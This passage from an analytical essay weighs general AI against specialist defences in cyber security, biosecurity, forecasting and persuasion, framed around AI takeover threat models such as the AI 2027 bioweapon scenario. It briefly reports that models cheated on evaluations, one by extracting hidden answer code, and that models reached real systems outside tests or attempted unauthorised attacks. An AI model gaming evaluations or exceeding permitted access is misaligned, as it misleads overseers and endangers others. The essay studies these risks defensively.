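Automated development could produce a new specialist system quickly, so Drexler's proposal deals well with retooling time. It handles Ngo's problem less well, because a service that builds other services still needs data or a way to test them. Something also has to divide a new problem into tasks and assign each to the right service. A system that could do this for any problem would need much of the breadth of a general AI agent, even if it stopped when the job was done. Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents, and wrote in a later post that the importance of such concerns was "assumed, not debated", according to *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

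### How long a task AI can finish

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this with a "50% time horizon". Its staff time human experts on a set of tasks, then estimate the task length at which an AI would succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

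METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If that rate continued, the task length would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in around 20 months.

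METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. These figures therefore don't measure how far ahead an AI can plan. Writing a strategy for a company might take a person a week, but finding out whether it was right might take ten years. An AI with a time horizon of a week could write the strategy without being any better than people at foreseeing its results.

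The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, and a computer can check most of the answers. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the overall quality of the work. Its November update added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The article also says that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. So AI has improved at this kind of work too, though it is still behind people.

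Tests on ordinary office work gave a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Barak and Edelman roughly predicted this gap between checkable work and judgement, but their explanation may be wrong, because designing a good test takes days rather than decades. The gap may instead exist because developers find it harder to train AI on work that computers can't mark.

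Better AI also helps the people who use it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used a randomly assigned AI model and had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on one task, but the 1.8-fold speed-up suggests that defenders would gain a lot from access to the newest AI.

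A tool with a short-term goal can still be unreliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Cheating within a single task is consistent with Barak and Edelman's argument that an AI programmer rewarded for each task separately would have no reason to sabotage one task to do better on later ones. But defenders who relied on a model that cheats would have to check whether it had done what they asked or had only appeared to.

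### Forecasting the news

Forecasting tests foresight more directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident that it would not outperform teams of people using simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

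The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and professional human forecasters. Each side gives probabilities for events over the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The site compares the combined forecasts of its ten professionals with those of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

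| Contest | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest scores, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals led by 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time, so the lead is almost no evidence of which team was better. It also doesn't prove that they were equal. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the result is compatible with a modest advantage for either team, but not with the 20-point lead the professionals had a year earlier.

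Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so combining more bots did not help.

AI has come closer to winning other contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In August, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville,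 a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP later reported that AI had taken the top two places in the cup.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far if "meaningfully outperform" means a clear victory over a team of experts. But it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2025, when the professionals were winning easily. The Metaculus results are not an exact test of the prediction, because the questions cover 17 subjects, including sport and space, and the published results do not separate out geopolitics.

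A tie could also mean either that the bots have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, as Barak and Edelman would expect, or that they are passing the human level and will keep improving. The scores cannot show how close a forecaster is to that limit. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record means little if the questions were easy, so the only way to judge forecasters is to compare them with each other. If there is a limit, further improvements in AI should bring smaller and smaller gains, especially on questions about the more distant future. Most contest questions resolve within a few months, so their results are weak evidence about planning over decades.

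Most of the successful bots are general language models inside specialised software. The winner of the spring contest used several general models and search services, ran them repeatedly and combined the results. Metaculus's own bots gave each model the same simple instructions and a summary of the news, and none reached the top ten. As in the ARC-AGI-3 games, the software around a model seems to matter a lot, and defenders could build that kind of specialist system quickly.

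### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Unlike forecasters, players of the board game Diplomacy face opponents who lie to them. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to win, but those allies are free to break their promises.

In 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program built to play Diplomacy. It combined a language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, with a separate planning system that predicted what the other players would do. In 40 anonymous games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. It mostly planned one turn at a time, judging how good each position was from what it had learned by playing against itself. So a program can do well at a long strategic game without planning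 far ahead, as long as it can judge whether its position is improving.

Cicero's success owed more to tactics than to diplomacy. In a 2024 study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues had it play about two dozen more games against people. It usually outplayed them but had more trouble deceiving or persuading them.

By 2025, general language models could play the whole game of Diplomacy without any special training. Alex Duffy of the media company Every had them play against each other, and OpenAI's o3 was by far the most successful, often because it deceived its allies. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), by Duffy and colleagues, describes software that lets almost any language model play, including fairly small ones. These models are much more general than Cicero, which could play only Diplomacy. But the results don't show that they were better at the game, because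 they played each other, whereas Cicero played people.

DipLLM is a closer comparison. Xu and colleagues made it in 2025 by giving a general language model some extra training on Diplomacy, and it beat Cicero in the version of the game without messages. The winner was again a specialist, but starting from a general model let its developers train it with 1.5% of the data used for Cicero.

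## Cyber security: general models and specialist systems compared

Computer security allows the most direct comparison between general models and specialist systems. Both can search the same program for flaws, and outsiders can check what they find by running the program or asking its maintainers. Attackers and defenders also begin with the same task, which is to find a flaw before the other side does.

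Attackers and defenders both need to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. An attacker then has to turn it into an exploit, meaning a working attack, while a defender has to write a repair and get it onto every affected computer. A system can be excellent at one of these steps and poor at the next.

### Tools built to find flaws

One of the oldest specialist tools is the fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. The computer scientist Barton Miller and his students named the method in the late 1980s, when random characters crashed between a quarter and a third of the standard Unix programs they tried. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs fuzzers on open-source software, had helped to find more than 13,000 security flaws in about 1,000 projects by May 2025. Code scanners instead read a program without running it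 and look for patterns that usually indicate a mistake. They can cover parts of a program that random inputs rarely reach, but they also raise many false alarms.

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that combined such tools with language models to find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA announced that together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote repairs for 11.

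The winner, Team Atlanta, was a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities. Its system used fuzzers to make programs crash, and general language models to help find bugs and write repairs. So the best specialist security systems of 2025 contained general models. The contest did not test them against a general model working alone.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and attributed the model's hacking skill to its coding and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

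A fuzzer can run a faulty line repeatedly without detecting the fault, because it may cause a crash only with very unusual inputs. A model that understands the code can work out those inputs. But Anthropic chose this example, and it does not show how many flaws fuzzers find that Mythos would miss.

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before others had similar models. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use.

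The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested Mythos on two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours in total. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated company was an easy target, since nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms.

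Other general models soon caught up with that first result. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos finished it in six and completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, so an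 ordinary customer would not get the same results. An AI acting against its developers' wishes might not have those safeguards either.

AISI has also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so some scores may be a little too high. More importantly, none of these exercises tested a general model against a specialist system. They show that general models are rapidly getting better at complete attacks, but not that a specialist system would do worse at any given step.

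### Small models shown the right code

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, made that comparison for one step. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, took a flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. He gave eight small or cheap models only the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the flaw. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised it. One of them uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it published the models' full answers.

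The test left out most of the search. Mythos had found the flaw in a whole operating system, whereas the small models received the function containing it, an explanation of where the function's data came from, and a request to look for security problems. This help made the flaw much easier to spot. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show that small models could find the flaw by themselves.

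A more damaging criticism came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave one of the small models the repaired function and found that it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions. They recognised the original flaw in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Fort accepted that his prompt had probably encouraged the models to report something. The eight-out-of-eight result is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that labels all code dangerous will recognise every real flaw.

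Fort also tested the models on a subtler flaw that Mythos had found in another operating system, OpenBSD, where it had gone unnoticed for 27 years. GPT-OSS-120b explained the flaw fully and one other model explained it in part. The other six failed to explain it, and a model that had done well on the FreeBSD flaw classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, dealt with the first criticism by searching whole codebases. Its search program is deliberately simple. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, covering details such as where outside data enters, and then uses the briefing to look for flaws. Several rounds of sceptical review follow, in which the model can search the rest of the code for evidence. The model cannot run the code or decide where to look next, and it examines each file separately.

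The program used GPT-5.4 nano, then OpenAI's smallest model, to scan about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD in ten hours. Computing cost less than $100 in total for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the accompanying tests. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review. Fort's team picked the 30 to 40 that looked most promising and checked them with AI coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one and began repairing it. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another, which had been in the networking code for about 26 years.

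The surrounding software also reduced false alarms. On its own, the small model GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three runs. Inside the scanner, it did not flag the repaired code in any of three runs, but it missed the original flaw once. Six models tested in the scanner found the original flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised one false alarm about it in 18 runs on the repaired file. The samples are small, and Fort's team already knew about the original flaw when it built the scanner, so the new flaws are better evidence than the repeated detection of the old one.

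Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE has found by other means. He also tried the models on older flaws, some of which none of them detected. His work supports a narrower conclusion than his titles suggest: cheap models can find real flaws in important software when used within a suitable system, but they do not find everything a frontier model can.

### When a general model works inside a specialist

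Whether this counts as a win for specialists depends on whether one compares models or whole systems. GPT-5.4 nano is weak, but it is a general model because it can also write letters and answer history questions. The scanner as a whole is a specialist system because it only looks for flaws, so far mainly memory errors in C and C++. Some models fall in between. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* mentions one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a general model that OpenAI modified for security work.

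The arrangement is more flexible than most specialist systems. Fort says that extending the scanner to other languages and kinds of flaw would be straightforward, and its users can switch to a better cheap model when one appears. In the break-even model's terms, the scanner has a short retooling time because it relies mostly on a general model.

The AISLE results suggest that a modest general model in well-designed specialist software can match a frontier model at part of the job, at a much lower price. This counts against the claim that defenders need the most capable general AI for every task, but it does not support LeCun's claim that specialised machines always beat general ones.

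Attackers can use the same combination, with open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. They were further behind on long attacks than on short exercises. They were also cheaper to run. One long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

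### The steps from a flaw to a repair

Focused systems compete best at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos appeared. But the organisations had also received a lot of free computing to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of them for the same money. In curl, a data-transfer program that several other AI scanners had already checked, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. For common kinds of flaw, a cheap focused system is probably the better buy, while a frontier model is more likely to find the subtle ones.

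A frontier model has a clearer advantage in confirming flaws. If a scanner raised a false alarm on only 1% of FreeBSD's 35,000 files, somebody would have 350 false reports to read. Epoch AI concluded that producing fewer false reports was one of Mythos's main practical advantages. Mythos can often build an attack that uses the suspected flaw, and if the attack works, the flaw is real. Fuzzers have a simpler version of the same advantage, because each crash comes with the input that caused it.

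The gap is widest in building working attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos took full control of V8 in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same surrounding software, and the best result for any other model, using its developer's own software, was two. In a broader test of 898 flaws, with some protections switched off and a limit of two hours each, Mythos succeeded on 157 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 15. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but outside researchers built both tests, and the V8 test's builders verified the results.

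The small models Fort tested could discuss ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed the method Mythos used to overcome the main obstacle, and Fort did not check whether their alternatives worked. He suspects that the gap would shrink if the models could use tools and test their ideas. That seems likely, but GPT-OSS-120b's good explanation of a flaw is not evidence that it could exploit one.

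Broad models have their clearest lead at the step attackers need most, which is awkward for defenders. Defenders also benefit from this step when they confirm flaws or decide which to repair first, but they can do a lot of useful work without it.

There is less evidence about writing repairs. The systems in DARPA's final, which used general models inside focused software, repaired about four in five of the planted flaws they found. A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Developers can partly check this by running the program's existing tests, but maintainers still have to accept the change. AISLE treats their acceptance as its main measure of success, and says it has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders have validated, across more than 30 projects. Nobody seems to have carefully compared a frontier model with a focused system at writing repairs.

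### Getting repairs to users

The last step, installing the repair, depends more on organisations than on AI. When Anthropic announced Mythos, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's technical post. Developers have since worked much faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large software companies now repair hundreds of flaws in one update. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, received over a thousand repairs to its core in one month.

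A patch protects only the computers that install it. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, while the owner of a factory machine may have to wait months for the next planned shutdown to install a patch.

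Suppose defenders need five days to find a flaw, five to write the repair and 55 to get it to half of the affected computers. An AI that did the first two steps instantly would shorten the total only from 65 days to 55. Amdahl's law describes this limit. Most of the defenders' retooling time is spent distributing the repair, which better flaw-finding does not speed up.

A repair can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. In the V8 test, the models received both the vulnerable software and the repair, which an attacker also has once a developer has published an update that many users have not installed. Mythos's 21 successes therefore suggest that publishing repairs faster could make slow installation more dangerous.

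Attackers were already faster than defenders. Verizon estimated that mass attacks on a newly listed flaw typically began after five days. If organisations repair half of their remaining vulnerable systems every 55 days, about 99% are still exposed after one day and 94% after five. An AI that cut the attackers' delay from five days to one would therefore hardly increase the number of vulnerable computers for any one flaw. It could do more harm by attacking many flaws and many organisations at once.

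### Attacks in autumn 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, has observed something close to this. It reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that security professionals wrote for testing their own networks. Like Fort's scanner, these attacks use a fairly ordinary general model inside a specialised system.

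The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This includes installing updates, limiting who can log in to what, and not leaving passwords or access keys where others can find them. But the attacks had become faster and more persistent. An AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

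For the takeover argument, this is evidence that an attack can become much faster without requiring defenders to do anything new. They respond to a stolen key in the same way whether a person or an AI stole it. Defenders who had prepared did well, and most of those who suffered had not taken steps that experts had recommended for years.

The agency can count only detected attacks, which it described as noisy and easy to notice. It warned that later tools may be stealthier. Its evidence also concerns criminals and governments using AI, and they may have no reason to attempt difficult attacks while easy targets remain. An AI with more ambitious aims would have to attack well-defended organisations too.

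There is a little evidence about AI systems acting without permission. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords, which exploit weaknesses that good practice would have removed. In a separate incident at AISI, Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised attack through software that other people rely on.

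The Zero Energy result, published a week after the NCSC's November account, makes that less reassuring, because two general models repeatedly broke into a network with stronger controls and no deliberate weakness. The NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). GPT-6 Astra appeared by early September. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, attackers could have a comparable model between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps.

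Defenders also have AI, but they cannot use it as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that automated defences would struggle to keep pace with AI-assisted attacks, at least in the short term. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses very little if their program crashes a hospital's computers by mistake, but a defender's program that does the same causes the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent, so somebody has to approve what it may do. On this account, defenders are slow because of their responsibilities, and a more capable specialist system would not remove the delay.

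### Software with a proof

For some software, formal verification offers an alternative to racing attackers to find and repair flaws. Programmers specify exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that its code does it, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. This work does not become obsolete when attackers improve, as is true of other defensive tasks that barely change.

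The best-known example is seL4, a very small operating system core. In 2009 its Australian developers completed the main proof, which showed that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. The proof took about 11 person-years, not counting the time spent building reusable tools. At the same rate, proving the 7.5 million lines that Fort scanned in FreeBSD would take about 9,500 person-years. It would be harder still because nobody designed FreeBSD with a proof in mind.

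General AI that can write proofs could greatly reduce this effort. It would suit defenders especially well because a small, well-tested checking program can reject bad proofs whoever wrote them, so defenders could use even an untrustworthy model. People would still have to write the specification, or at least check it carefully, and a proof that a program meets the wrong specification may protect nothing. For a messaging program or a web browser, even defining "secure" is difficult.

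Defenders can benefit from verifying only part of a system. In a DARPA programme in the 2010s, engineers put seL4 into the computers of an unmanned helicopter, where it separated the flight controls from less critical software. The organisers then gave a team of professional hackers control of the software that ran the camera. The hackers could crash that software but could not reach the flight controls from there.

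## Biological attack, persuasion and physical force

An AI that could not break into well-defended computers might try to take control by releasing a disease, persuading people to help it or using armed machines. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considered such attacks in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, kills most of them within hours and sends drones after the survivors.

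### Would defenders stand still?

Buterin's main objection is that the attacker's technology advances enormously in the scenario while everyone else's barely changes, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

He thinks a biological war fought with AI would be extremely dangerous, and he does not predict an easy human victory. But he thinks an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. That risk deters only an AI that can safely wait. One that expected its developers to retrain it next month would have much less to lose by attacking.

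In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that real events would probably be less clean than his scenario, and that he could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike. Such a war would at least give defenders time to build new specialist systems. He also agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack. But he considered humanity's position grim if a deceptive superintelligent AI had already won the trust of its developer and the US government, partly because he expected it to have a large lead over any friendly rival.

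Buterin's defences also depend on each other. He assumes that local authorities control their own physical security, that the AI cannot hack all of them at once, and that the AI does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. An AI that failed to defeat a biological defence directly might therefore still get people to switch that defence off.

### Defences that must recognise the threat

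Biologists can order custom DNA from specialist manufacturers, many of which use software to screen each order against sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins. This specialist system is well placed because many different projects have to pass through it, but it works only if it can recognise a dangerous sequence.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used openly available AI design programs to rework proteins of concern and found that existing screening tools could not reliably detect the new versions. The team then developed and deployed updates, after which the tools detected an average of 97% of the versions that were more likely, according to computer predictions, to keep their original function.

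The defence therefore became outdated, but its owners could repair it without starting again. The 97% figure applies to designs from the programs the team tested. It does not measure how well the tools would work against an AI that had practised on the updated versions. In Go, newly trained attackers repeatedly got past the repairs to the program KataGo.

Thirteen months later, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that the abilities of AI agents may have made many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. All three work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes DNA screening, and Alexanian also worked on the 2025 study. They remain optimistic about screening, but accept that it may one day become less robust than they had hoped.

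Rules take longer to change than software. In May 2025, a US executive order called for a new DNA screening policy, which the White House issued in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy requires federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers whose screening software a government standards institute has verified, but it does not cover privately funded buyers. The institute will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the software, so it may update the technical parts faster than the government can revise the policy.

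### Defences that work on any pathogen

Air filters and masks can block airborne pathogens that nobody has identified. A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter removes at least 99.97% of airborne particles of the size hardest to catch, and an N95 mask at least 95%. Germicidal lamps use ultraviolet light to damage the genetic material that every virus and bacterium needs.

Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and modest improvements to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so this would be just enough to stop measles from spreading.

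The multiplication assumes that each measure works wherever people infect each other. If only half of all infections happened in places with cleaner air, the fourfold reduction there would become a 1.6-fold reduction overall, and the combined reduction from all the measures would fall from 18-fold to about 7-fold. Measles would still spread, but the original strain of Covid-19, which each infected person passed to about three others, would not.

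An early trial of germicidal lamps suggests that coverage matters a great deal. During a 1941 measles outbreak in the Philadelphia area, the engineer William Wells found that about 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with lamps, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. Trials in other schools found much smaller effects or none, probably because the children also infected each other elsewhere, such as on school buses. In a trial in four Australian care homes, published by Shoubridge and colleagues in 2025, respiratory infections were about 9% less frequent with lamps in the shared areas, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

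These defences hardly go out of date, but most places do not have them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention surveyed American state schools in early 2022, two years into the Covid-19 pandemic. About 39% had replaced or upgraded their heating and ventilation systems, and 28% used HEPA filters in classrooms. In 2020, US officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95 masks in a year. The national stockpile held about 750 million in January 2022, just before the government gave away 400 million of them. These figures are several years old, and comparable counts of germicidal lamps are hard to find.

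Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt the wolves. Kokotajlo replied that the choice should depend on the case, and that society deals with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Airborne disease is probably one of the better cases for armour. Air filters also reduce ordinary flu and smoke, so a building's owner gets some benefit from them even without an attack.

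Some monitoring falls between screening and filtering. A standard PCR test finds only the genetic sequences its designers chose in advance. Reading all the genetic material in a sample can reveal a sequence that nobody has seen before, and repeated samples can show whether it is becoming more common. Buterin relies on this monitoring to detect a disease that spreads unnoticed. This monitoring works without a description of the pathogen, but somebody still has to decide that an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous and act on the alarm.

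### How AI changes people's minds

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much different changes to the AI added to its persuasive effect.

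| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
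| Information about the individual participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power raised persuasiveness by less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o. Choosing the best reply raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a much larger general model.

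The specialist system in this experiment contained a large general model as well as a small one. The small model, Llama, wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations chose the one it predicted would work best. So the experiment does not show that Llama alone could have matched GPT-4o.

The models persuaded people best when they made many factual claims, even though those claims were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were mostly a by-product of making so many claims.

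*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared general models with human specialists, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, but the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations. When they returned, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

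The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at a human pace. A debater typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, not from a deeper understanding of people.

The same study also shows that a general model may need little adaptation for a new task. With new instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 raised money for Save the Children from people who had just received a £1 bonus. It increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

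The effects on opinion had faded by the time of follow-up interviews five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. An AI would therefore have to keep talking to people to maintain public support, but not to get an official to approve something the same day. The experiments are only weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade guards to betray their employer, because they tested whether paid participants would give up a few pence or change their view of a policy.

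### Can a tool protect people from persuasion?

Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI that talked people out of delusions caused by AI, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Researchers have since tested several defences against persuasion, with mostly encouraging results.

The cheapest defence against AI persuasion is a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some read that developers or users can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Their opinions moved about half as far as those of people who read no warning. Telling people which side the AI would argue for gave no detectable extra protection.

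Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may protect them less when the AI has good evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories, and such a warning did not detectably weaken its effect. The data make it very unlikely that the warning cut the effect by half. Removing the facts from the AI's arguments made them much less persuasive. This is good news when the AI is right, but a hostile AI could also pick true facts that support its case.

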